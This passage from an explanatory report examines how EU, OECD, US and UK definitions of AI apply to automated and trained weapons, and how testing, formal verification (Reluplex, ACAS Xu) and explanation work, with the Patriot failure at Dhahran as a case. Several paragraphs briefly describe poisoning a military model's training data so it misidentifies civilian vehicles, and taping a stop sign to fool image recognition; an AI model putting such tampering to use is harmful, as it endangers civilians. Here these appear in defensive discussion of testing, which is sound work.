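The EU took most of its wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The two definitions are nearly identical, and both depend on inference, but the OECD's omits the EU preamble's exclusion of human-written rules. The OECD definition is part of a non-binding recommendation, so it creates no duties for weapon builders.

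The US defence authorisation act for 2019 gives several alternative definitions of AI. Software counts as AI if it can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. It also counts, whatever technique it uses, if it performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". The Phalanx gun arguably meets this second test because it deals with unpredictable attacks and nobody approves each burst, although a navy could reply that a crew standing by to switch it off is significant oversight.

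Congress adopted another definition in a 2020 law on AI research. According to CounselStack, a legal database, President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI uses this definition. This definition requires a system to perceive its surroundings and "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". The four conditions only compare measurements with thresholds. The tracking software that supplies those measurements may do more, because it estimates an object's path from a series of radar echoes, and such an estimate is a simple model. Phalanx would probably stay covered if the Pentagon set the scope of Directive 3000.09 using the 2019 wording, but a manufacturer could argue that the 2020 wording excludes it.

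The White House budget office, OMB, chose the 2019 definition for civilian agencies but narrowed it in a March 2024 memorandum, which excluded systems whose behaviour depends only on "human-defined rules". In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* replaced that memorandum but kept the exclusion. Under the 2024 memorandum, no system was too simple to count as AI, even if it had few parameters. The memorandum differed from the European guidelines on this point, and it would clearly have covered the invented five-number model.

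Neither memorandum governs weapons. The 2025 memorandum exempts AI that is part of a "National Security System", a legal category that includes equipment built into weapons. In a footnote, OMB refers agencies to other policies for such systems, including Directive 3000.09. Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that the Biden administration's memoranda had the same exemption.

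In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a new legal definition. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that people were still confused about what the term meant. The new name alone does not change which software the American rules cover, though a new legal definition could.

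### Definitions written for armed forces

Two defence texts apply to weapons and define AI. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not binding. The declaration describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or drawing conclusions. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously, reduce unintended bias and use methods and data sources that their own defence personnel can audit.

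The British text, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), is the Ministry of Defence's internal directive on dependable AI, issued in November 2024. It builds on the ministry's 2022 AI strategy, which describes AI as a family of technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, "especially when the machines learn from data". The word "especially" stresses trained models without excluding anything else.

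Both texts leave open whether older weapons count as AI, because people change their minds about which tasks require intelligence. In the early years of SAGE, working out which defences could reach an incoming bomber was skilled work for trained staff. Few people would now call that calculation intelligent. A close-in gun might have counted as AI when it entered service but be considered ordinary automation today, even though it does the same job.

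### One classifier under seven definitions

The invented air-defence computer has three versions: the four written rules, the trained model, and a hybrid in which the trained model feeds hand-written engagement rules. The last three columns below show whether each version would count as AI if the military exemptions did not exist.

| Definition | Does the text govern weapons? | Written rules | Trained model | Hybrid |
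|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its preamble | No, military use is exempt | Probably not AI | Probably AI | Probably AI |
| OECD, 2023 | No binding duties | Unclear | AI | AI |
| US statute of 2019 | Only where another rule uses it | Arguably AI | AI | AI |
| US statute of 2020 | Only where another rule uses it | Unclear | AI | AI |
| OMB memorandum, 2025 | No, national security systems are exempt | Not AI | AI | AI, but duties cover only some parts |
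| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, but not binding | Probably AI | AI | AI |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Yes, inside the UK ministry | Unclear | AI | AI |

The hybrid counts as AI under every definition because the exclusions in the European and OMB texts apply only to software whose rules all come from people. The duties in the OMB memorandum, however, apply only to functions that implement AI or rely on it. In the hybrid, they would apply to the classifier and probably to the rule that fires when the classifier's probability is high enough. They would not cover a separate rule that keeps the gun from firing over a harbour, although a mistake in that rule could be just as deadly.

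A little arithmetic shows how software can move in or out of scope while doing exactly the same job. With a cutoff of 0.9, the invented model engages any object whose score is above about 2.2. Adding the constant 12 to both sides gives the condition:

0.02 × speed + 0.03 × descent + 3 (if no valid reply) + 4 (if seeker-band emission) > 14.2

A programmer could have written this condition by hand after studying old radar records. The hand-written version would fire at the same objects as the trained one and shoot down the same friendly jet. Under the OMB memorandum, only the version whose numbers came from a training program would be AI. The EU's definition probably leads to the same result. An inspector who had only the finished code could not tell the two apart and would have to ask the company how it arrived at the numbers.

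A developer can plausibly claim to have chosen a model's weights by hand only if the model is small. An image classifier has millions of weights, so the line between hand-chosen and learned weights is easier to enforce for large neural networks.

### The argument that trained weapons need their own rules

Supporters of separate rules for trained weapons have those large networks in mind. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that governments designed their existing controls for weapons that are mostly rule-based and do not adapt. Modern AI, in their view, adds decisions that people find hard to interpret, behaviour that shifts with new inputs, and performance that declines after deployment. They propose extra oversight for a system that meets both of these criteria:

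- It needs machine-learning or AI methods, such as neural networks, in order to function, and these methods create risks specific to AI, such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, or gives advice on them, with some degree of autonomy. A human may or may not oversee it.

The paper calls these criteria behaviour-based, but a hand-coded weapon that behaved identically would not meet the machine-learning criterion. The paper gives Harpy as an example of an older weapon that existing rules already cover, because its simple tracking functions behave predictably. Harpy does match signals predictably, but it is not predictable whose radar it will find.

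The proposed category is also wider than Directive 3000.09 in one respect, because it includes software that only recommends targets, if it needs AI to do so. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that people under time pressure defer to such advice. Their proposal would cover many command systems that the directive does not treat as autonomous weapons, but would leave Phalanx and Harpy under the older rules.

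Their argument centres on testing. Engineers may train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and keep adjusting it until it does well there. Those adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, even though it was trained on tropical landscapes too. Hand-written thresholds can have the same problem if programmers keep tuning them on one test range, but the programmers can at least see which condition they have changed.

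ARI accepts that older automated weapons have caused tragic accidents, but argues that engineers could trace the weapons' logic afterwards. It also stresses attacks that have no obvious counterpart in hand-written code. An enemy could secretly alter training data so that a model consistently misidentifies civilian vehicles as military targets while appearing to work normally. It could also alter the objects that a model has to identify. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make image-recognition software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

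These dangers are real, but rule-based weapons already face similar ones. Tampering with training data resembles feeding false intelligence to the people who write rules. If a country transmitted misleading radar signals for years, its rivals' programmers might store the wrong frequency band. The tape trick resembles imitating a stored radar signal. The greatest difference is how well defenders can prepare. Programmers know which signals their rules react to and can list the obvious ways to fake them. A neural network may react to details that no person chose or noticed, so testers have no complete list to work from.

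Some of ARI's evidence comes from older systems. To show that AI is brittle, it quotes a 2016 CNAS report by Paul Scharre on autonomous systems that fail badly when "pushed beyond the bounds of their programming". It also quotes his warning that enemies can exploit an autonomous system whose behaviour they can predict. That warning applies especially to hand-written rules, because an enemy who learns a fixed threshold can fly just below it every time.

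### Certification and a five-second window

ARI asks the US Congress for two measures. The first is certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The makers of an AI system would have to show that it meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability, and provide a "model card", a standard document that describes what the system can and cannot do. ARI wants this done early because decisions about data and design are hard to reverse once a weapon is in service.

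Most of the model card would suit hand-written software. For the four air-defence rules, it might look like this:

| Item on the card | Entry for the four rules |
|---|---|
| Representative training data and its gaps | None, unless programmers list the flight records behind their thresholds |
| Conditions in which testers have validated the system | Diving missiles and civil air traffic |
| Conditions in which performance should decline | Missiles that fly level, aircraft with faulty transponders |
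| Known failures from testing | A friendly jet labelled as a missile |
| Uses for which the system is not certified | Defence against sea-skimming missiles |

Only the first of the card's five items assumes that the system was trained. The other four would be useful for the four rules as well, and a buyer who read them would know not to rely on the rules for defense against sea-skimming missiles. But ARI proposes certification for AI systems and contrasts modern AI with the if-then code in Aegis and Patriot. Under a definition of AI like OMB's, the makers of the four rules would not have to fill in the card.

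The other measure requires at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this minimum if a mission required a waiver and Congress was notified. The measure exempts time-critical defensive systems, which is understandable because the diving missile in the invented example covers 3.5 kilometres in five seconds.

ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. According to ARI's summary, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and they gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites is a laboratory experiment on drivers in automated cars. Its findings may not carry over to air defence, because most adults are familiar with road scenes, whereas an air-defence operator has to interpret symbols on a screen. ARI also writes that an operator cannot process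 and override the machine's recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. If so, five seconds is too short, and ARI describes it as a minimum that guarantees nothing.

The time limit would apply to both Harpy and a drone with a neural network, regardless of how their software works, since both can attack without a human decision and neither is a defensive system. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot wait for an operator's answer, so it would need a waiver or a different design. ARI mainly argues about what is new in machine learning, but this proposal addresses a problem that crews of hand-coded weapons have faced for decades.

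### Objections to a line based on technique

The most serious objection to defining AI weapons by technique is that the definition leaves out dangerous weapons. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft while running what ARI calls if-then code, so a rule limited to trained models would not have applied to it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could reply that older weapons would still fall under older rules, including Directive 3000.09 in the United States. That reply is persuasive only where the older rules are strong. A country with no such directive could adopt separate AI rules, announce that it had dealt with autonomous weapons, and leave its hand-coded ones unregulated.

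A definition based on technique can also include too much. The invented five-number model is no harder to read than the four rules, yet most of the definitions would count it as AI. Its makers might then have to document opacity that it does not have. The European guidelines exclude very simple models to avoid this, but that leads to a further argument about which models are simple.

A company could also avoid AI rules by relabelling a trained model. It could copy the numbers from a small model into ordinary code and present them as an engineer's choices. It could do the same with a decision tree, a type of model that training produces in the form of if-then conditions. Hybrid systems might also fall outside the rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria cover a system only if it needs AI methods to function. Suppose a missile can home on heat using hand-written code and also carries a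 neural network that helps it tell tanks from trucks. Its maker could argue that the missile functions without the network, even if crews never use it that way.

There is little evidence that weapons makers redescribe their software to escape rules. Neither ARI nor Simmons-Edler and colleagues document a case. This is not very reassuring, because the EU AI Act and the OMB memorandum exempt weapons, so companies have had little reason to try. There is a hint of the same concern in civilian law. The AI Act lets some companies decide for themselves that their systems are not high-risk. The European Commission proposed that these companies should no longer have to register such systems, but Cooley reports that lawmakers refused. Lawmakers apparently wanted a public record of who uses the exemption, but that doesn't mean they had found abuse.

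Companies may also be tempted to do the opposite and describe hand-coded software as AI. According to ARI, the US Secretary of War has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", so contractors who hope to benefit have a reason to use the label. They could then face duties written for trained models.

Governments can avoid much of this by deciding which weapons a rule covers according to what the weapons do, and considering how the software works only when deciding how particular duties apply. Supporters of separate rules would still get some of what they want. For instance, Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that Directive 3000.09 does not explain how large a model update must be before the weapon needs another review. The Pentagon could answer that question for trained models without removing hand-coded weapons from the directive.

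The AI Act already contains a clause of this kind, although the Act does not apply to weapons. Article 10, as the European Union reworded it in July 2026, sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk AI systems that use training. For high-risk systems that do not, the standards apply only to test data. If a defence ministry copied this clause into a rule that covered all autonomous weapons, the makers of the four air-defence rules would have to show that their test flights included enough sea-skimming missiles and friendly jets with broken transponders, but they would not have to produce training data that never existed.

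## What testing and proof can show for each kind of software

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The four air-defence rules in the invented example would pass verification, because the computer applies them exactly as written, but fail validation, because a sea-skimming missile could sink a ship that relied on them. For a trained model, even verification is difficult. Nobody writes down what the model should do with every possible radar track, so its specification is usually a set of labelled examples and a score it must reach.

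### Testing hand-written rules

Testers of hand-written software write tests for each requirement, using normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure how much of the code the tests ran, because code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't call for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage measures that civil aviation uses.

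The weakest measure, statement coverage, requires tests that run every line at least once. Branch coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. If the programmer of the four rules typed "or" instead of "and" between the last two conditions, the computer would need only a missing reply or a seeker-band emission, not both. Tests with the diving missile and the airliner would produce the right label both times and reach full branch coverage without revealing the mistake. The weapon would then fire at any fast, diving jet with a broken transponder, even one with its radar off.

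For the most critical aircraft software, regulators expect a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Five tests are enough for the four rules:

| Test | Fast enough | Descends fast enough | No valid reply | Seeker-band emission | Specified label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missile |
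| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a missile |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not a missile |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not a missile |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not a missile |

Tests 4 and 5 both expose the mistaken "or".

Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, so a tester could easily try them all. Twenty conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, while MC/DC needs at least 21 tests, one more than the number of conditions. A computer running 100 tests a second could still try every combination in about three hours, so exhaustive testing is possible in simulation, if not with real aircraft. With 36 conditions, the same computer would need almost 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems. Most had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. NASA's software handbook advises engineers to simplify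 requirements with many conditions if they can, and to use MC/DC when they cannot test every combination.

A team could reach 100 per cent MC/DC on the four rules and still deliver unsafe software to the navy. The friendly jet is the same case as test 1, and the sea-skimming missile fails two of the conditions, so the computer gives each the label that the specification calls for, even though both labels are wrong.

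Programmes can also fail to apply test methods properly. The Defense Innovation Board described testing for older systems as well established, but *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that testing of such software was often flawed. Some programmes tested against inaccurate models, and some never tested the whole system together.

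### Proving that rules behave as specified

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a program has a stated property for every possible input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes two main ways to do it. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, an engineer builds a mathematical proof with the help of software.

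Under the four rules, the computer never labels an object a missile if the object gives a valid reply. The proof is one line long, because the label requires all four conditions and one of them is the absence of a valid reply. The result holds for every speed and rate of descent, including those nobody has tested. The proof does not show that friendly aircraft will reply, because that depends on their transponders.

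Proof becomes much harder as programs grow. Checking whether any combination of yes-or-no conditions leads to a forbidden outcome can take far longer as conditions are added, and no known method is guaranteed to stay fast. According to the guidebook, large and complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even if it contains no machine learning. Aegis is probably more like that software than like the four rules.

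### Testing a trained model

Testers learn very little about a trained model from code coverage. The invented five-number model does the same arithmetic for every object, so one test runs all of it, and a second test with an object on the other side of the cutoff covers the other outcome. Testers have to judge the model by its results on data instead.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) describes four sets of data for developing and testing a model. Developers use the first to train the model and the second, called validation data, to tune it. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure the same thing. The fourth includes examples unlike those in training, and the testers keep it secret so that developers can't adjust the model to suit that test.

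The choice of score also matters. Suppose that testers have 1,000 radar tracks, 50 of them missiles, and that the model labels 60 tracks as missiles, 45 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of missiles it found, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "missile" labels that are correct, is 75 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all tracks it labelled correctly, is 98 per cent, even though a weapon acting on those labels would have fired at 15 aircraft. Testers should calculate the same three figures for the four rules, since MC/DC does not measure how often the rules are wrong.

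Stress tests, which add bad weather, broken sensors and missing measurements, suit both kinds of software. Distribution shift is harder to test, because testers have to guess how the place of use will differ from the training data. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes a network that researchers trained to recognise German traffic signs. It classified 96.45 per cent of German signs correctly, but 88.17 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent of Chinese ones. The researchers had removed types of sign that do not exist in the German collection, so unfamiliar types cannot explain the drop. The error rate on Chinese signs was about five times the rate on German signs, although a driver would probably have seen little difference between them.

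Testers of such a network need samples from each country where people will use it. An engineer checking the four rules for a new place can start by reading their thresholds.

Both kinds of software need tests against hostile inputs, which are cases an enemy designs to cause a mistake. One team plays the enemy, so the result depends on how inventive that team is. A weapon that passes has withstood only the tricks the team thought of. With a trained model, the team should also consider whether an enemy could have tampered with the training data.

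Training also involves chance, so the same data can produce different models in different runs. A test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested. If engineers retrain the model, even on identical data, they need to test it again.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a weapon has gone through n trials without a failure. Let p be its chance of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

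(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A hundred live firings without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. No armed force will fire 30,000 missiles to test one weapon, so testers have to run nearly all of these trials in simulation, and the simulator may be wrong.

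Nothing in the formula is specific to software, so it applies equally to rules and to models. But Hayhurst and colleagues object to this whole approach, writing that the usual statistics of quality assurance work well for physical devices but "do not apply to software". A worn part may fail at random, whereas the four rules give the same answer to the same input every time, so running the diving missile through them 30,000 times amounts to one trial. The same is true of a model with frozen weights.

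The bound can still be useful if testers draw situations at random from those in which forces will use the weapon. Then p is the share of situations that the software gets wrong, and the randomness comes from which situation arises. Testing for combat rarely meets this condition.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 objects in a simulator is a friendly jet with the faults that make the computer label it a missile, and that the computer gets everything else right. The chance that 30,000 trials include no such jet is about 74 per cent, so the testers will probably see no failures and report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which is correct for the simulator. In a war, however, battle damage might break so many transponders that 1 in 500 objects is such a jet. The failure rate would then be 20 times the reported bound. A million more trials in the same simulator would make the estimate more precise,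 but only for the simulator's mix of objects.

An enemy makes this worse by choosing inputs deliberately. If it finds one kind of input that defeats the weapon, it may use that kind in every later attack, so a failure that was very rare in testing can become normal.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that protected the nearby air base, never engaged it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to a rounding error. The auditors went through the relevant code themselves.

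When Patriot's radar picked up an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then searched only the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. For the prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, and its 24-bit registers could not store the result exactly because one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. Each tenth of a second came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second, so the error grew for as long as the system stayed on.

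| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the target was outside the range gate. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong part of the sky for the Scud.

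The designers built Patriot for Europe, where they expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move often, running for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, it stayed in fixed positions for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Both changes made the problem worse, because the shift grows with the target's speed and with running time. This was a distribution shift, even though Patriot had no training data, because the conditions of use no longer matched those the designers had assumed.

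On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate was 20 per cent off centre after eight hours. At 50 per cent, Patriot would lose its target, which by simple proportion would happen after about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant. Turning the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

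The standard tests could easily have missed this fault. Testers could have reached full branch coverage in an afternoon, while the clock error was still harmless. They could also have run 30,000 simulated Scuds, each against a freshly started computer, and seen no failures. A formal proof would have caught the error only if the engineers had modelled both the rounding and days of continuous operation. If they had assumed a few hours of operation, as the designers did, the proof would have been valid but would not have prevented the failure at Dhahran. The system needed a simple endurance test, in which it was left on to see what happened. The Army ran one after the war.

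A trained classifier in the battery would not have saved the barracks, because it would have received its data from the same misdirected radar. In a hybrid weapon, ordinary code for clocks, coordinates and communications surrounds the model, so testing the model alone is not enough.

The Israeli warning also depended on recorded data. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, which is how the Army learned of the shift. Field records are equally useful whether Patriot fails to fire, as at Dhahran, or fires at friendly aircraft, as it did in 2003.

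### ACAS Xu, one function in two forms

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, allows an unusually direct comparison because engineers have built the same function both as a lookup table and as a set of neural networks. It uses the speed and course of its own aircraft and a nearby intruder to advise either that the way is clear or that the aircraft should turn. Like an air-defence computer, it quickly turns a few measurements into a decision about another aircraft, although it is not a weapon.

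The table stores values for a large grid of situations. A computer calculated the entries, but engineers can still go through them like a very long list of rules. To check that the system never reports "clear" when an intruder is close and on a collision course, they can look up every entry for such situations, but they also have to check how the system fills in the gaps between entries. The networks learned to imitate the table using less memory. They accept any combination of measurements, so engineers have no list of entries to go through.

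Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found another way to check neural networks. They worked on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes. A ReLU node passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so it is either active or inactive. Once we know which nodes are active, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which an old method called simplex handles well. But 300 nodes have 2^300 possible patterns of activity, far too many to try.

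Reluplex mostly avoids trying every combination of active and inactive nodes. It searches for an input that would violate the property and lets some nodes temporarily break their rule during the search. It then repairs these nodes one at a time, and splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when it has to. If the search finds a violation, engineers have an example to study. If it shows that no violation is possible, the property is proved.

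Katz and colleagues proved that a network's advice was always "clear" when the intruder was far enough away, and never "clear" when the intruder was close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs could not alter the advice. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

For the properties they check, these proofs are better than any number of trials because they cover every input in the stated range. A trained model can therefore have the same kind of guarantee as a table or a list of rules, at least if it is small and its inputs have a clear meaning. The guarantee also has the same weakness, which is that it doesn't ensure the inputs are correct. If a clock error like Patriot's gave the network the wrong position for the intruder, the proof would still hold and the aircraft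 might still collide.

### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of an annual contest for these tools set 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. The winning tool calculates bounds on the network's output over a range of inputs, and splits the range into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

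Image networks are much harder to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, while the largest image classifier in the contest has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Researchers proposing a problem on object detection replaced the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification "an open problem".

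Besides their size, image networks are hard to verify because nobody has a formula for what a tank looks like, whereas engineers can define "close and on a collision course" in numbers. For image networks, engineers usually prove something narrower, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will alter its label. Such a proof is useful against some hostile inputs, but it does not cover other pictures, including one of the same tank under a camouflage net.

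The tools can have bugs too. The contest includes problems with known answers to catch them. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10.

Research on larger networks continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) presents a framework based on Reluplex for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It still cites the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. For now, a manufacturer might be able to prove important properties of a model that classifies objects from a handful of radar measurements, but one whose drone recognises vehicles on video would have to rely mainly on test data, plus proofs about hand-written parts such as the code that keeps the drone inside a permitted area.

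### Which test duties apply to both kinds

American test guidance covers both kinds of software, though not equally well. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual covers "AI-enabled and autonomous" systems. It defines an autonomous system as one with the authority to decide without human intervention, whether or not it contains an AI model, so a hand-coded weapon can qualify. But many of the manual's procedures assume a trained model, which it contrasts with conventional systems whose logic people have "manually coded". The manual also leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

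The September 2025 guidebook is clearer on this point. It is advisory and covers AI based on either machine learning or "complex programming rules", but not automatic systems without complex rules. It would probably cover Aegis, but the four invented rules might be too simple. A separate volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), deals with the AI components themselves. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March on a new cyber security test manual, which applies to all of the department's systems, whatever kind of software they use.

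The main test duties in Directive 3000.09, the manual and the guidebook apply as follows.

| Duty | Hand-written rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Test in realistic conditions against a simulated enemy | Applies | Applies |
| Try invalid inputs and failed sensors | Applies | Applies |
| Check that users notice and handle unexpected behaviour | Applies | Applies |
| Test safety features again after a change | Applies | Applies, also after retraining |
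| Keep some test cases from the developers | Applies to scenarios | Applies to data |
| Watch for changed conditions after fielding | Compare with the designers' assumptions | Compare with the training data |
| Document training and validation data | Nothing to apply to, unless people tuned thresholds on records | Applies |
| Allow for differences between training runs | Nothing to apply to | Applies |
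| Reprogram quickly on new input data | Counterpart: update the threat library | Applies |
| Test for poisoned data | Counterpart: check the sources of the threat library | Applies |

Some of the most useful checks hardly depend on the kind of software. The guidebook describes a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety processes, but before the flight tests, a team of experts examined how the people, the software and the aircraft would interact. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the testers made 49 changes to their procedures. In some cases it was unclear how control would pass between the human and the software, a problem that a hand-coded autopilot could also have had.

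The duty to document data can apply to rules if people used data to tune them. Suppose programmers try 50 speed thresholds on the same 200 recorded flights and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Its score on those flights will probably overstate its accuracy, so they should set aside some flights for a final check and tell the buyer which ones they used. If they instead based the threshold on the known speed of a missile, there is no tuning data to document, though the buyer could still ask for the source.

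A threat library is the collection of stored signals and flight patterns that a weapon compares with its sensor readings. When an enemy changes its radar or buys a new missile, someone has to update the library, and a bad entry can be as dangerous as a badly trained model. Updating a weapon this way can come close to retraining it. Between August 1990 and February 1991, Patriot's engineers adapted its software to the Gulf as information came in from crews, intelligence and Israeli recorders, and they modified it six times during the conflict. They ran no training program, but the Army was still learning from data and fielding changed software each time.

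Fast updates have a drawback for either kind of software. A Patriot battery had to shut down for at least one to two hours to install each new version, and could not defend anything in that time. A commander deciding whether to accept that gap needs to know how serious the fault is. A duty to reprogram quickly should therefore require each update to come with a plain statement of when the old version becomes unsafe, which for Patriot would have been "after about 20 hours".

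## What can be explained about a rule and about a trained model

When the air-defence computer in the invented example labels a friendly jet as a missile, people who ask why may want to know which steps led from the radar measurements to the label, why the designers chose those steps, or whether the label is right for this aircraft. A good answer to one question can leave the other two unanswered.

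The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. An engineer who maintains the software has weeks to study it and wants to know what to change. An operator has a few seconds to decide whether to stop the engagement. An investigator comes afterwards and has plenty of time, but has to work from whatever the weapon recorded. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends finding out what every such group needs, and warns that too much detail could delay operators' decisions at a critical moment.

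### The trace of a wrong identification

An execution trace is a record of the steps a program took. For the friendly jet, the trace of the four hand-written rules would look like this:

| Condition | Measured | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 320 m/s | Above 300 m/s | Met |
| Descent | 70 m/s | Above 50 m/s | Met |
| Identification reply | None | No valid reply | Met |
| Radar emission | In seeker band | In seeker band | Met |
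| Label | | All four conditions | Missile |

An engineer can reconstruct the whole decision from these lines and work out what would have changed it. For example, if the jet had flown 20 metres per second slower, the computer would not have labelled it a missile.

The trace contains the figure of 300 but no reason for it. If the programmers wrote down where they got it, the engineer can look it up. Otherwise the engineer has to guess, which can be dangerous. Suppose the programmers added the descent condition to protect fast friendly jets in level flight. A later engineer who knows only that the rules miss sea-skimming missiles might delete the condition and lower the speed threshold to 250. The computer would then fire at those missiles, but also at friendly jets in level flight that have a broken transponder and a radar in the stored band.

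No one can tell from the trace that the jet is friendly, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder and an enemy jet that doesn't reply produce the same entry. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a flight plan or a radio call. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had the same problem. A trace of its software would have accurately recorded that no object had appeared in the range gate, while the Scud was in another part of the sky.

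Some traces are also incomplete, because many programs stop checking as soon as one condition fails. For the sea-skimming missile, which flies at 280 metres per second, such a program would record only that the object was too slow. If an engineer then lowered the speed threshold, the computer would still miss the missile, because the missile does not descend.

### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Researchers encountered these limits in the 1970s with MYCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on infections, using rules drawn from interviews and discussions with specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it explained its advice. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing "HOW" showed the rules behind an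 earlier conclusion. MYCIN also recorded which rules had failed and why, so a doctor could ask why it had not reached some other conclusion.

William Clancey then tried to use the same rules to teach medical students, and found that they left out much of what students needed. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but did not contain the reason for it, which a doctor needs to know to weigh a child's teeth against a life-threatening infection.

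The order of a rule's conditions could also hide its writers' reasons. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because its writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. In the rule, the age limit looked like one more piece of medical evidence. The order in which MYCIN tried its rules had no medical basis, since it depended on when someone had typed them in.

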